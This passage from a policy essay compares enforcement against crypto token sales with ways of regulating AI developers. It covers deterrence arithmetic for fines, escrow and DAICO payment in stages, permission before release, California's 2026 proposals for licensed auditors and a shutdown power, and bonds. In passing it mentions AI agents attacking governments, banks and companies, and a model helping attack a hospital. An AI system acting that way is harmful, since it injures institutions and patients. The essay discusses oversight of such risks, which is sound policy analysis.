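An early order works better partly because the seller still has most of the money and knows who paid it. Once tokens trade, the first buyers have sold to others, and a court has to decide who deserves the refund. A late fine also lets the seller use the money in the meantime. If Block.one had put $4.1 billion in an account paying 2 percent a year, the interest would have covered its $24 million fine in less than four months.

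But the injunction also stopped Telegram from keeping its promise. The company abandoned the network in May 2020. Buyers recovered most of their money but lost any benefit the project might have brought them. A regulator that blocks an AI model takes a similar risk, because the model may be safe and useful.

The SEC could act quickly because it only had to persuade the judge that it would probably prove the sale unlawful. It did not have to show that Grams would be a bad investment. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if it only had to show that a developer had not completed a test required by law. It would need far more time and evidence to show that the model was too dangerous to release.

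### When breaking a promise pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard economic account of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, breaking a promise pays when

G > p × S

where G is what the developer gains by breaking it, p is the probability of a sanction and S is the sanction's size. If skipping a test saves $10 million and the developer has a one in five chance of paying a $20 million fine, the expected fine is $4 million, and skipping the test pays.

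Block.one's fine fails this test even assuming the SEC was certain to impose it. The company might have raised much of its $4.1 billion in a registered sale, but if skipping registration brought in even 1 percent more, it gained about $41 million, which is more than the fine.

Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report that the AI developer Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. That comes to about $183 million of revenue and $20 million of adjusted operating profit a day.

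Now suppose a developer of this size could gain $20 million, one day's profit, by skipping a safety test. The table uses the state maximums listed by KPMG and the limit in the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much revenue | Probability of the maximum fine needed to deter the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | Even certainty is not enough |
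| New York and Illinois | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes, then 24 | Even certainty is not enough |
| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days | About 1% |

The European figure is based on a maximum fine of about $2 billion, calculated by using four times the third-quarter revenue as a year's turnover. The real limit would be lower, because the AI Act uses the previous financial year and Anthropic has been growing fast. If that year's turnover had been a quarter as large, the maximum would be about $500 million and the necessary probability about 4 percent. A regulator that inspects companies regularly could still achieve that.

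The result for California depends on how a court counts violations. Twenty violations could bring $20 million in fines. No court has yet decided how to count them under SB 53, so a developer that skipped a monthly test for two years might have committed one violation or 24. The same uncertainty applies to the consumer protection law that California is using against OpenAI. The maximum fine under that law is $2,500 per violation, but if a court counted each misled user separately, fines for 8,000 users could reach $20 million.

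All of these are maximums. A court or regulator can impose much less, and vague wording also lowers p.

### What the formula leaves out

For a listed company, investors' reaction could matter more than the fine. Anthropic's share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion, so a 0.1% fall in its share price would cost shareholders $1.5 billion. But investors might not punish a company for skipping a promised test, especially if that brought a profitable release forward. They would have more reason to react if an accident made the breach public.

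Suits by shareholders or injured people can add to the cost. An injunction can be worse than a fine or a suit, because it takes away the gain. The court order against Telegram ended its whole project, which was a bigger loss than its $18.5 million penalty.

The formula also assumes that somebody weighed the consequences and chose to break the promise, but many failures are careless. When nobody reads a monitoring alert, there may have been no decision for the prospect of a fine to change. A fine can only give executives a reason to hire enough people to read the alerts, and a fine worth eight minutes of revenue is a weak reason. Some staff would run the tests without any fine because they believe in them, which may be why voluntary frameworks have worked as well as they have.

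### Paying a developer in stages

A buyer who withholds payment until delivery doesn't need to estimate how likely a fine is. In a milestone escrow, a third party or a smart contract holds the money and releases part of it each time the developer completes an agreed piece of work. A token seller might receive 20 percent at the start, 30 percent for a working prototype and the rest when the network opens.

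A smart contract can check a date or a payment, but it can't determine whether the prototype works, so the parties need a trusted person or a vote to decide.

In January 2018, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a version based on votes, which he called a DAICO, a combination of "DAO" and "ICO". Buyers would send ether to a smart contract as usual, but the developers could withdraw it only at a limited rate, which Buterin called the tap. The developers could lower the tap but not raise it. Token holders could vote to raise it if they liked the progress, or to shut the project down, in which case the contract would return the remaining ether in proportion to their tokens.

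Suppose a project raised $12 million with a tap that released $500,000 a month to the developers. If they had shown nothing after six months, the holders could vote to close the project and share the remaining $9 million, or 75 percent of what they had paid. By comparison, Paragon's buyers got back 1.4 percent through the SEC, years later.

Buterin had to prevent a handful of voters from deciding for everyone. One possibility he suggested was that a proposal would pass if the share of tokens voting yes, minus the share voting no, minus a sixth of the share not voting, was above zero. If no one voted against it, a proposal would need yes votes from just over 14 percent of all tokens.

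A DAICO limits how much a bad developer can take, but it doesn't check whether the developer has delivered. Token holders may not understand the software, or may vote for whatever they expect to raise the token's price, and the founders may hold enough tokens to influence the vote. The contract also held ether, which lost more than 90 percent of its value between January and December 2018, so an honest team paid in stages could have run out of money for reasons unrelated to its work.

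Few projects tried the DAICO design, since a seller who could get all the money on the first day had little reason to accept less while buyers weren't insisting on it. The best known is The Abyss, a game distribution platform that raised about $15 million in the spring of 2018. No study appears to have compared delivery by DAICO projects with delivery by ordinary token sellers, so the case for the design is still largely theoretical.

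### Permission as the AI counterpart

Nobody pays an AI developer specifically for its safety promises, so there is no payment to withhold. Governments could instead withhold permission to train or release a model until someone has verified a safeguard. For example, a developer whose model could help with biological weapons might have to show that an independent team had attacked its filters for two weeks without finding a reliable way past them. If the team found one, the developer would have to repair the filters and have them tested again before release.

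Payment on delivery changes the developer's incentives more than a fine does. The developer can't collect the revenue first and argue about the breach later, and it has a reason to have the safeguard ready early because each day of delay holds up that revenue. The arrangement also puts more pressure on the verifier, whose signature may be worth millions of dollars a day to the developer.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a partial version of this. Before training a model, developers would have needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

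Some large companies now support part of the idea. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing before the most advanced models are released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backs stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. Neither position necessarily requires a developer to pass. Compulsory testing produces evidence, but it resembles payment on delivery only if a failed test blocks the release.

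A requirement to get permission before release would also have applied too late to prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face, because the models involved were still experimental. To cover such cases, a government would have to set conditions for training, internal use or dangerous tests. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats these as separate gaps in UK law, listing controls on training and internal deployment alongside safety evidence before release and a power to stop.

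### California's November 2026 recommendations

In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and companies, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the rules as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. Newsom also told agencies to speed up work on two laws he had recently signed, SB 813 on independent verifiers and AB 1405 on a registry of AI auditors.

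The state's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on November 18, after consulting four outside experts and the emergency services office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent verifiers should test models during training, development and deployment. The table compares the main proposals with SB 53. It also uses details from Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) and Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

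| Subject | SB 53 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own | The state sets a minimum, drawing on national and international standards |
| Outside testing | The developer explains how it uses outside assessors | Compulsory at every stage |
| Choice of auditor | The developer | The state licenses auditors, and should consider assigning them to companies |
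| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 48 hours in most cases |
| Shutdown | No state power to order one | Developers demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| AI that designs AI | No limit | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state can impose a cap |

If the state assigned auditors, developers could not choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The panel also wants California to be able to revoke the license of an auditor that lacks independence or expertise.

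Saxena (2026), in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that the state could use the shutdown power in an emergency, when a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. The governor's office calls this a "kill switch", but Newsweek describes a series of interventions.

None of this was law by early December. Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted legislation, and he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators were due back on December 7. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported that Newsom also planned an executive order letting agencies prepare for the new rules before the legislature approved them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI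 Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The case against the recommendations

In his 2024 veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Standards for every AI company would address that objection, but a start-up with ten employees can't afford the testing that Anthropic can. The state could apply a few basic rules to all companies and reserve continuous testing for the most capable models.

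Another objection comes from the Carnegie study *Trust, but verify*, which warns against fixing rules too early. This warning counts against a law that names a particular test or passing score. It applies less to rules on keeping records, isolating dangerous tests or proving that a shutdown works, because the state can check those without settling how to measure risk.

The shutdown power raises the hardest questions because officials would have to decide within hours, relying mostly on the developer's own information, and a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on the model. By contrast, a restraining order against Telegram harmed few people outside the company and its investors. The procedure in that case is still a useful example, because the first order was temporary and a judge heard both sides before extending it.

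An order may also achieve nothing when it is most needed. The state can compel a developer that refuses to contain a model, but an order won't help if the developer has lost the ability to do so. Neither of them can recall weights that someone has stolen or published. The requirement to demonstrate a working shutdown beforehand is therefore probably more useful than the power to order one.

Federal law could replace whatever California adopts, although Newsom has asked Congress to take up the framework or treat it as a minimum. A developer might also move some work to another state, but the existing law applies to any frontier model that operates in California.

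Some campaigners think the plan is too weak. The report recommends standby authority to cap automated AI research once it creates a material risk of catastrophe, but says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, argues that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late. The campaigners' concern is justified, because the companies hold most of the evidence about the trigger, as they do with conditional promises in safety frameworks. Disclosure of computing power would help. But an immediate cap would need a definition of automated research that separated dangerous work from programmers' ordinary use of AI, and a hasty definition could get that badly wrong.

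### Why a refund cannot repair a safety failure

A refund with interest leaves a token buyer roughly where they would have been without the sale. If an AI model had helped someone attack a hospital's computers, refunding customers' $20 monthly fees would do nothing for the patients. Damages could pay for some of the harm, but they can't bring back someone who died, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the developer owns. Beyond that point, the threat of damages is also a weaker deterrent, because the developer has nothing more to lose.

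Money set aside in advance is a closer substitute. Under a 1977 federal law, US coal companies have to post a bond before they open a surface mine. The regulator releases it in stages as the company restores the land, and can use the money to do the work if the company doesn't. Like escrow, the bond gives the company a reason to finish, but it protects neighbors and the public instead of buyers.

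An AI developer could post a similar bond before a release and forfeit it if an auditor found that a promised safeguard was missing. This would work for breaches that cause limited damage, such as an intrusion into another company's systems. Regulators can estimate the cost of filling in a mine, but nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a catastrophe caused by AI, and no sum would undo one. For the worst risks, the check has to come before the developer trains or uses the model.
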